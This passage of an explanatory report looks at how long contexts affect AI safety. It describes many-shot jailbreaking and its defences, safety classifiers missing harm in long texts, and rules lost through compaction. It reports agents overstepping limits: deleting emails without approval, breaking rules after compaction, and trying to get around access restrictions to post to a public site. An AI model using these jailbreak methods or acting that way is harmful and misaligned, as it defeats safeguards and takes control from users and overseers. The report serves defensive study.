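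Epoch AI nevertheless sees very long contexts as a possible way for models to keep learning after training. People get better at a job partly by remembering what went wrong last time. A model with months of its own work in its context window could learn from its mistakes in a similar way, without any change to its weights.

If a million tokens hold half an hour of screen recordings, ten billion would hold about eight months of continuous recording, or roughly three working years at eight hours a day. Text is far more compact. Epoch AI estimates that everything a person reads and thinks at work is about 35 million tokens a year, so the ten-million-token windows already on sale would hold more than three months of it.

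Some evidence supports the idea. Models can notice and correct mistakes in their own reasoning, and they can use a correction again if it stays in the context. In Snorkel AI's tests of learning across related tasks, described earlier, GPT-5.4 did better with its plain context than with a memory tool or a notepad. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle time to review recent work and store what it has learned in a more useful form, as text or directly as a KV cache.

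The main objection is that much of what experienced workers know never appears in text. Epoch AI accepts that a written summary would lose some of this knowledge, but thinks a much larger window would leave room for a richer record. Someone would still have to record the work digitally and give the model access to it. The model would also have to learn from material messier than the worked examples in most experiments on in-context learning. In those experiments, the gains usually levelled off long before the window was full. The record would also include the model's own mistakes, and users already restart long conversations because models keep returning to earlier errors.

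Memory is another obstacle. At the KV cache size worked out earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, 35 million tokens would fill the memory of about 226 H100 GPUs for one user, and ten billion would fill about 65,000. Even designs with much smaller caches would have to improve enormously to make ten billion tokens affordable.

Test-time training avoids this growth by updating the model's weights to store what it reads. NVIDIA reports that the method of Tandon and colleagues runs 35 times as fast as full attention at two million tokens. But that method recalled details poorly, so an assistant that learned this way might pick up an office's general habits and forget a specific instruction it received months earlier.

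## Why do many examples in a prompt weaken a model's refusals?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still learn from its prompt. When a prompt shows an assistant complying with hundreds of such requests, the model becomes more likely to comply with the next one. Researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking, since a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The technique worked on all five models Anthropic tested for a 2024 study. Several large models released since resist it much better, and developers now back up a model's refusals with separate filters.

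### The 2024 experiments

Anthropic made the weakness public on 2 April 2024, after briefing other developers in confidence. Its paper *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) links the weakness to the growth of context windows.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt contained a series of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaved badly, followed by a new question. The researchers looked at three kinds of behaviour:

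- Answering harmful requests, which covered violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated matters such as drugs and gambling.
- Answering yes-or-no questions the way a person with a malevolent personality would.
- Insulting a user who had asked a harmless question.

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, with up to 256 examples. Five examples never worked, but 256 worked consistently. For harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to change the behaviour of all five models on the personality questions.

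A separate group within the team wrote its own code and repeated the test on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. Against Claude 2.0, the method succeeded more often than any other jailbreak in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

The model's refusals could weaken even on subjects that none of the examples covered, so it wasn't just copying harmful answers from its prompt. The examples seem to change what kind of assistant the model imitates. This makes the weakness more serious, because a person could use it to get information they didn't already have. However, the basic method needs API access, because ordinary chat products don't let users insert an invented conversation history.

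### The power law

Counting harmful answers is a crude measure, because a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks much like one that always refuses. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. A loss of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 1%, a loss of 2.3 to 10%, and a loss of 0.7 to 50%. Averaged over many requests, the loss followed a simple curve:

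loss = C × n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of examples, or shots, in the prompt.
- C sets the starting level. With one example, the loss is C + K.
- α (alpha) sets how fast the loss falls as n grows.
- K is the floor that the loss approaches when n is very large.

A curve of this form is called a power law. If K is zero, every doubling of n multiplies the loss by 2^(−α). If α is also 0.5, the loss halves each time the number of examples quadruples.

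The curve fitted once the prompt held enough examples and continued to fit up to hundreds of them. A developer can therefore measure the loss on shorter prompts and estimate how many examples a successful attack would need, even if the model has not yet given a harmful answer.

### Why the weakness is hard to remove

When Anil and colleagues gave models examples from six harmless tests of knowledge and reasoning, the loss again fell as a power law. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning from bad examples. If so, the ability that lets a model learn a bank's categories from its prompt also lets it learn to behave like an assistant that never refuses. Weakening that ability in general would make the model safer but would also take away the useful gains described earlier.

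A similar curve doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, since many unrelated processes follow power laws. Anil and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, the copying heads described earlier, and found two mechanisms in it that produce power laws. They left open whether real language models use either of them.

Larger models tended to learn faster from the examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they had a higher α on many tasks and needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. Making a model larger could therefore worsen this weakness unless its safety training also improved.

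Anil and colleagues also cite a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues. If a model treats its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, and weighs that evidence as probability theory requires, then for any behaviour the model is capable of, there is a prompt long enough to bring it out. Real models may not work this way, and the prompt might have to be longer than any existing context window.

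### What training achieved in 2024

A defence can change the curve in three ways. Raising C makes harmful answers less likely at any given number of examples, but adding more examples can offset this. Bringing α close to zero would make adding examples almost ineffective. Raising K enough would keep harmful answers unlikely however many examples the prompt contained.

Ordinary safety training mainly raised C and did not lower α. This was true both of fine-tuning on good answers and of reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers.

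Training against this attack had the same result. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it with up to 30. They also used reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, again with attacks of up to ten examples. Both methods raised C, but additional examples still lowered the loss about as fast as before, and K didn't change noticeably.

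The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of a higher C. K is zero throughout, and the probability corresponding to each loss is in brackets.

| Examples in the prompt | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 (14%) | 4.0 (2%) | 6.1 (0.2%) |
| 64 | 1.0 (37%) | 2.0 (14%) | 5.3 (0.5%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1.0 (37%) | 4.6 (1%) |
| 1,024 | 0.25 (78%) | 0.5 (61%) | 4.0 (2%) |

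When α is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same loss if C doubles, for instance 64 instead of 16. A longer window can hold the extra examples. The longest prompts in the 2024 study had nearly 70,000 tokens, so a million-token window has room for about 14 times as many examples of the same length. At this α, that would offset a nearly fourfold increase in C.

Raising C protects a model much more when α is smaller. Doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/α), which is 1,024 when α is 0.1. Few attackers could fit 1,024 times as many examples into a current window. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for a model with a limited window, but they doubt that the protection will last, because an attacker who combines many examples with other jailbreaks can lower C again.

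### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

Limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A developer can instead check or alter each prompt before the model sees it. Anil and colleagues tried two alterations on prompts with 205 examples, using requests from the deception category. Adding examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings at the start and end lowered it to 2%. They had not yet tested whether the warnings made the model less useful, such as by making it refuse harmless requests.

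### Better fine-tuning

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning could flatten the curve after all. They combined it with a filter that removes from users' messages the special markers chat models use to separate the user's words from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can apply this filter to anything a user sends, so an attacker has to imitate the markers with ordinary text.

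The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 texts, a mix of normal conversations and attacks that ended with a proper reply. Half of the attacks used the real markers and half used imitations. Two other language models then judged the answers to new attacks, most of which had 48 examples. The table shows the share of answers judged appropriate, averaged over the two judges.

| Test set | Original model | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
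|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 55% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 37% | 99% | 99% |

The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. In one test, it had to work out from the prompt alone that it should label each digit in a string as odd or even, and it did as well as the original model. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. The main side effect was in style. In long everyday conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%.

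This is the best evidence that a developer can reduce harmful in-context learning while keeping the useful kind. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 results to the imitation markers in their training data, because a model trained without them didn't learn to resist attacks that used them. But some of the protection may come from the model's small size. They suspect it had trouble recognising imitation markers as a conversation, which a larger model would do more easily. In the 2024 experiments, changing the markers altered C but hardly affected α.

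Longer prompts could also bring the problem back. After fine-tuning, the loss on the first set of harmful questions still fell as the number of examples grew. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin to succeed again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length they could test, but a quarter of the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 models accept. The estimate is rough because it extends a trend well beyond the data.

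### One refusal at the end

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal representation of the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. With one example, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests, which the model refuses. Each increase in the number of examples moved it closer to the representations of harmless requests, and after 16 it lay among them.

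Their explanation is that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning. They show that, to a first approximation, reading a set of examples can shift the model's internal state in the same direction as a training step on those examples. This fits the finding that the attack gradually gets stronger as examples are added. However, their formula averages the shift over all the examples, so it doesn't by itself explain why 200 examples should have more effect than 20.

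If harmful examples act like harmful training, an example of a refusal might counteract them. Chen and colleagues therefore add one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, just before the model answers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on HarmBench with 32 examples in the prompt.

| Model | No defence | One refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
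| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper gives Llama's 63.5% for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another, so the exact number of examples is uncertain. In tests with up to 256 examples, the defence kept the success rate at or below 4.2% on all four models tested.

The position of the refusal matters a lot. For Llama, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with it in the middle. This probably explains why refusals at the start did so little in the 2024 test. It also casts some doubt on the fine-tuning explanation, since the order of the examples would matter less if each one added a small effect of its own. The last refusal may work mainly as a strong cue for what to write next.

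Even so, the cue didn't make the models refuse everything. On one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama wrongly refused 9.2%, compared with 9.0% without the defence. One of two fine-tuning methods in the same study raised this to 28% and still let 25% of many-shot attacks through. The added refusal took about 0.05 seconds per request. But the tests used attacks that other researchers had already published, so they don't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed to get around it.

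Even without an added defence, newer models were much less vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking than Claude 2.0. With 256 examples, it succeeded only 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. For models that run on a company's servers, the company's own filters may account for part of this. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation worked much better, succeeding between 36% and 100% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

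All these defences rely on the examples weakening refusals through what they teach the model. But Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length matters more than the content of the examples.

### Current models

The strongest models of late 2026 are harder to jailbreak in general. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

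The system card describes two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the filters that protect the public service. One uses a fixed set of difficult prompts written by other AI models. The other lets an attacker adapt over several turns and try repeatedly, and Astra passes only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI doesn't present either as a test of many-shot jailbreaking. The results are good evidence that Astra's refusals are stronger than earlier models' refusals, but they don't give its α or show how its refusals change as the number of examples grows.

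Developers also no longer rely on the model's refusals alone. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six points at which a defence can act: during training, when screening the input, when altering the input, inside the model as it runs, when revising the output, and when screening the output. A filter that screens the output can judge the final request and the answer without reading the examples, so adding more examples wouldn't necessarily weaken it.

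Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much a developer can rely on such safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with additional protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. That protection allows the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic describes the cybersecurity safeguards for the earlier Fable 5 as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses.

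Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The company accepts that the filters also block some harmless requests. Filters protect only models that a company runs itself, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning would still protect a downloaded model against many-shot attacks, but they point out that a user with the weights can undo it.

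## Does length alone make a model less safe?

A long text can make a model more or less likely to refuse a harmful request, even if nothing in the text is harmful. In the main experiment on this question, refusals rose in one model and fell in another as the prompt grew, while the ability to carry out tasks mostly declined. Separate safety classifiers also miss more harmful content in long texts, although checking the text in pieces recovers most of the loss. In long sessions, the best-documented problem is that rules given early lose their effect, especially when compaction removes them from the context.

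### Harmful tasks in a padded prompt

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that agents carry out with simulated tools. Some tasks are harmful, such as spreading disinformation, and others are harmless. The study used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions and the name of the first tool, so failures were more likely to come from prompt length than from task difficulty.

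They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler, either before or after the task. The filler consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on related subjects, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. The table compares prompts without filler to the longest prompts with random tokens after the task.

| Model | Context window | Success on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
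|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | fell from 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell to zero | fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | fell by 10 points | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested | stayed very high |

Grok has two figures because the paper's summary gives 10%, while its results section reports that refusals halved. The summary also reports that the models with the two largest windows lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks. That fits Grok, whose performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1-nano declined more gradually. In the detailed results, its score on harmless tasks halved at 200,000 tokens.

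The kind of filler also mattered. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles, random tokens and other tasks. Filler before the task did less damage than filler after it, probably because it left the instructions closer to the steps the agent had to take.

### Why refusals and ability both matter

A fall in refusals doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 90% of those it attempts, or 18 in every 100 it is given. If in a long prompt it refuses only 40% but completes just 10% of those it attempts, it completes 6 in 100, a third as many. Grok 4 Fast was in roughly this position at 200,000 tokens, where it could no longer do even the easiest harmless tasks.

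If the same model had kept its ability in the long prompt, it would have completed 54 of every 100 harmful tasks. Models have become much better at using long inputs since 2025, so a developer can't count on a loss of ability to offset weaker refusals. In a mild example of this, DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed fairly capable, and its score on harmful tasks rose somewhat between zero and 50,000 tokens while its refusals fell slightly.

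A rise in refusals can also be misleading. GPT-4.1-nano refused more at 200,000 tokens, but it was also much worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than its safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens it refused less than at 200,000, while its performance on harmless tasks kept declining.

The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that refuses after several steps may already have gathered information or sent messages. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but their share grew with context length, especially for Grok.

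The experiment covered only four models, none of them from Anthropic, and the hosting companies' filters may have caused some of the refusals. The results are good evidence that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold on long ones, but they can't show whether the rate would rise or fall in a current model.

### Safety classifiers and long texts

The separate filters described earlier include classifiers, which label prompts and answers safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers and variants on texts of about 250 to 32,000 words. As the texts got longer, the share of harmful texts they caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, mainly because the harmful passage made up less of the text. The classifiers still recognised harmless texts about as well as they did at shorter lengths.

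The researchers tested two remedies that need no further training. One splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, has the classifier check each piece separately, and flags the whole text if any piece is flagged. The other adjusts a small set of the classifier's attention heads that concentrate on harmful passages at every length. It divides the attention scores in those heads by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between scores. Dividing by 0.5, for instance, turns a lead of 10 points into 20. By the formula given earlier, that would raise a single token's share of the attention among a million tokens from 2% to 99.8%.

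Both remedies begin with an ordinary check of the whole text. If that check flags the text, the flag stands. Otherwise, a table gives the best setting for a text of that length, with separate entries for prompts and answers. Chen and colleagues chose these settings on part of their main test and used them unchanged on four other tests. The next table shows the averages for six classifiers.

| Test | No remedy | Sharper attention | Checked in pieces |
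|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 64.9 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | 73.6 | 79.8 | 100 |
| Another published attack with long prompts | 65.0 | 75.2 | 81.3 |
| Long answers, first set | 51.8 | 71.4 | 78.5 |
| Long answers, second set | 53.6 | 68.8 | 76.0 |

For the two attacks, the score is the percentage of harmful texts caught. For the other tests, it is the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms. Averaged over the five tests, checking in pieces raised the score from 61.8 to 83.6, and sharper attention raised it to 74.3.

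Checking texts in pieces helped most where the classifiers' scores had fallen most. On the main test, their score fell from 82.7 on the shortest texts to 40.2 on the longest without this method, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with it, a decline about seven eighths smaller. The method made almost no difference for the two classifiers that already did well on long texts.

Checking the text in pieces takes more compute because the classifier usually has to read it a second time. Sharpening the classifier's attention takes little more compute than an ordinary check, but it requires access to the classifier's internals.

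False alarms could become a problem at greater lengths. A text of 32,000 words has about 63 pieces of 512 words. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless piece in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 6% of harmless texts of that length. A million-token prompt has nearly 1,500 pieces, and the same classifier would wrongly flag 77% of harmless prompts that long. A developer using the method on prompts of that size would need a much lower error rate per piece, or a second check on whatever the classifier flagged.

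### Whether early rules hold without compaction

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session of up to 25 turns. In the second turn, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every answer, and five forbade something, such as bullet points.

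Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always followed the requirement to include the incident number. The same difference appeared in three of the four models with detailed results. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, kept almost all the rules throughout. A possible reason is that a model that follows a requirement has examples to copy in its earlier answers, whereas obeying a ban leaves no such examples.

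Length seems to explain only part of the decline. Much of the added text described 20 cloud-computing tools. When Gamage tested two other models with neutral descriptions of similar length, the content of the original descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of their effect. Formatting rules are also only a stand-in for safety rules. A model that breaks a rule against bullet points won't necessarily reveal a password, and Gamage leaves that test for later work. Repeating the formatting rules during the session restored compliance.

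Newer models have kept to their goals better. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents traded shares in a simulation. Every agent drifted from its assigned goal to some degree, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to it for up to 100,000 tokens. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the simulation with newer models, which kept to the goal of maximising profit for 30 steps despite messages urging them to put the environment first.

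Several of these models did worse when they took over a 30-step run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The history was 30 steps long in both cases, so the worse results came from its content. Harmful examples in a prompt have a similar effect, though here the examples were an agent's earlier actions.

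### Rules after compaction

In February 2026, the director of alignment at Meta's AI division reported that an agent had deleted emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before the context passed 100,000 tokens and a summary replaced it. The user then told the agent to continue but approved no deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

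In 75 sessions, the summary dropped the instruction to wait. These included 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, so the model violated that instruction in 37% of the sessions where it was lost. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task itself. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

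*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result with seven models and nine tasks. No model broke the rule while it was in context, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs. In a closer analysis of five of the models, they broke the rule in 38% of runs where the summary had omitted it and in none where the summary had kept it.

Compaction mainly increased violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. These violations rose by 50 points, compared with 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's personal data. Without any rule in the prompt, the models did what the rule would have forbidden in 47% of runs, because most of the requests were ordinary. After compaction, the models had lost the information that a particular action was forbidden, rather than becoming less cautious in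 general.

*Governance Decay* also separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of length, though only in contexts of about 6,000 tokens. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when the full text was in its context. When it had a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time. After Chen put the rule back, the model never broke it.

Length does affect what a summary keeps. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of one set of agent records kept about 90% of users' constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer at 100,000. Across their main tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints.

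*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that compaction loses constraints by rewriting the context, not by shortening it. It cites an experiment in which placeholders for old tool results worked as well as summaries. But that experiment measured how many tasks the agents solved, and according to Salle and colleagues, both methods kept the original instructions in place. In Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping only the last five turns, without rewriting them, lost practically every constraint given at the start, so keeping a constraint depends on whether its text stays in the context.

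The remedy is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any constraints, and add the list to each summary. The list contained more than 90% of the constraints. With the list added, a model asked to choose between an allowed and a forbidden response chose correctly at least 93% of the time. With the summary alone, it chose correctly 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Chen's version copies the rules into the context after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules in the system message, which many agent programs don't compact, didn't weaken at all.

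### What developers report about long conversations

Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare each model with an earlier one in conversations of several turns. Anthropic rates Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall, and notes that the newer model raises concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. It describes Claude Opus 5 as in line with Opus 4.8. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results show little change between models, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of length, because a conversation of several turns can still be short.

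A longer conversation can also help a model behave safely, because it gives the model more evidence of what the user intends. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole exchange can reveal a danger that no single message typically does, and reports significant gains over earlier models. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* describes a related safeguard that summarises earlier warning signs for the model. In OpenAI's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses rose by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others.

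### Whether padded prompts resemble real sessions

Many of these experiments surround a short task with filler. A real session consists mostly of text about the work, including the model's own reasoning and mistakes, so a model may behave differently there. Random tokens are the least realistic filler, and the results for GPT-4.1-nano suggest they do more damage than ordinary prose.

Researchers have responded partly by using more natural text. *LongSafety* (2025) contains 1,543 tests, each pairing a text from the internet with a related request that poses a safety risk. But the texts average 5,424 words (about 7,000 tokens), less than 1% of a million-token window. Chen, Wu and Hu repeated their classifier tests with real chats, computer code and Chinese text as filler. Detection still fell by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest texts, and checking the text in pieces raised the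 average F1 score by 12 to 24 points.

The evidence on lost instructions from real material is mixed. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from real software bug reports and found that no compaction method kept more than 29% of them. In the real programming sessions described earlier, 81% of users' instructions survived. The models that summarized those sessions were probably stronger, so the 17% average is likely too pessimistic for the best current agents.

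Developers can also build tests from their own records. To test GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI used mostly very long conversations that included undesirable replies from earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes tests built from real incidents. In one incident, a model that could work for very long periods was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the project's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour trying to get around its access restrictions, then posted the results on GitHub.

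OpenAI paused internal use of the model after several such incidents. It found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions made them follow those instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can stop a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

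## When should a longer context lead to a new safety assessment?

When a developer raises a model's context window beyond the largest size it has tested, it should test the model again, at least with a short set of tests that use the extra length. The company frameworks don't list a longer window as a reason to test again. OpenAI's comes closest, because it covers significant changes to a model already in use. Users can also add examples or use more tokens without the developer doing anything, so the original assessment has to allow for that.

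### Margins and triggers

A safety assessment tests one set of weights with a specific context window, prompts, tools, token budget and filters. Any of these settings can change later without new weights, as Claude Sonnet 4's context window did.

A safety margin is the gap between what a model can do in tests and the level at which the developer would have to strengthen its protections. Suppose a developer puts that level at 50% of a group of dangerous tasks, and its model completes 30%. The margin is 20 percentage points. It has to be large enough to cover errors in the tests and any improvement before the next assessment, such as gains from better prompts.

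A re-evaluation trigger is a rule about which changes require the developer to test a model again. Triggers work well for the context window because the developer sets the limit and knows when it changes. They don't suit the number of examples or an agent's step budget, because a customer can go from 10 examples to 1,000, or let an agent run for ten times as many steps, and the developer may never notice. The assessment's safety margin therefore has to cover everything users can already do.

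Margins are hard to measure. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, mentioned a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and that its methods couldn't confidently predict one, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

When the evidence is unclear, a developer can assume that the margin is gone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule it out. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out capabilities at its highest risk level for cybersecurity. It then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an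 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through such an assessment. Either of two changes was enough:

- A fourfold increase in effective compute, on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. Effective compute expresses a better test result as the increase in training compute that would have produced it.
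- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation, which included "improved prompting and agent scaffolding". (Scaffolding is the software that runs an agent.)

The policy applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a longer window could have met the fourfold test if it raised the scores enough. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, so a later change to the window would not have shown up unless someone ran the tests again.

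Many-shot prompting counts as improved prompting. However, Anthropic used a fixed interval of six calendar months because it could not measure how much such improvements added. A longer window would not have brought the next assessment forward unless the official in charge of the policy ordered one early.

Using more tokens can improve a model's performance as much as a fourfold increase in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared groups of models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about a tenth as much compute as the others needed 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score (1.6 million versus 111,300). At that rate, using five times as many tokens makes up for a fourfold difference in training compute. This estimate is rough because it comes from different models on one test.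 A model with a larger context window also doesn't necessarily use more tokens.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules risk reporting mainly by date rather than by model release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

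Lengthening a model's context window without changing its weights probably wouldn't lead to a separate analysis. The rule is about deploying a model, and the comparison is with the strongest models Anthropic has analysed. A cheaper or older model could gain a lot from a longer window and still be weaker than those.

The next Risk Report would still have to cover the model, but if Anthropic lengthened the window just after one report's cut-off date, about seven months could pass before the next report came out. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next one can follow six months later.

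Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own judgement. But they welcome the reports, partly because Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead with a model.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) best fits a longer context window. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and it applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold for which OpenAI has not already prepared safeguards. Its examples include "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding "significant new features".

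A window five times as long could reasonably count as a significant new feature. But for a new assessment, the change must also make OpenAI's existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". If the original tests already covered the longer window, the report would still apply. In unclear cases, a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

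The framework also calls for tests at "the highest-capability tier of system settings", with the best available agent software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI takes this to include the longest window the model accepts, not just the longest one on sale, many later increases would need no new test. The framework doesn't settle this point, but it does describe any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring together safeguards during training and deployment.

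Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and these are large enough to undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

These conditions concern what the model can do, so a longer context window could meet both without any change to the weights. But Google DeepMind checks for such increases in capability "upon the completion of a post-training run", and raising the context limit doesn't involve one. An engineer could therefore raise the limit enough for the model to meet both conditions without triggering the check.

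Google DeepMind's second safeguard is its alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. The company tries to use suitable agent software and enough computation in its tests, and it may test more often if progress is too fast for the margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. This safeguard helps with a longer context window only if the tests are long enough to use it.

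### Laws in Europe, California and New York

Williams and Freund name the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that drew on these company frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI sets out in more detail how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements.

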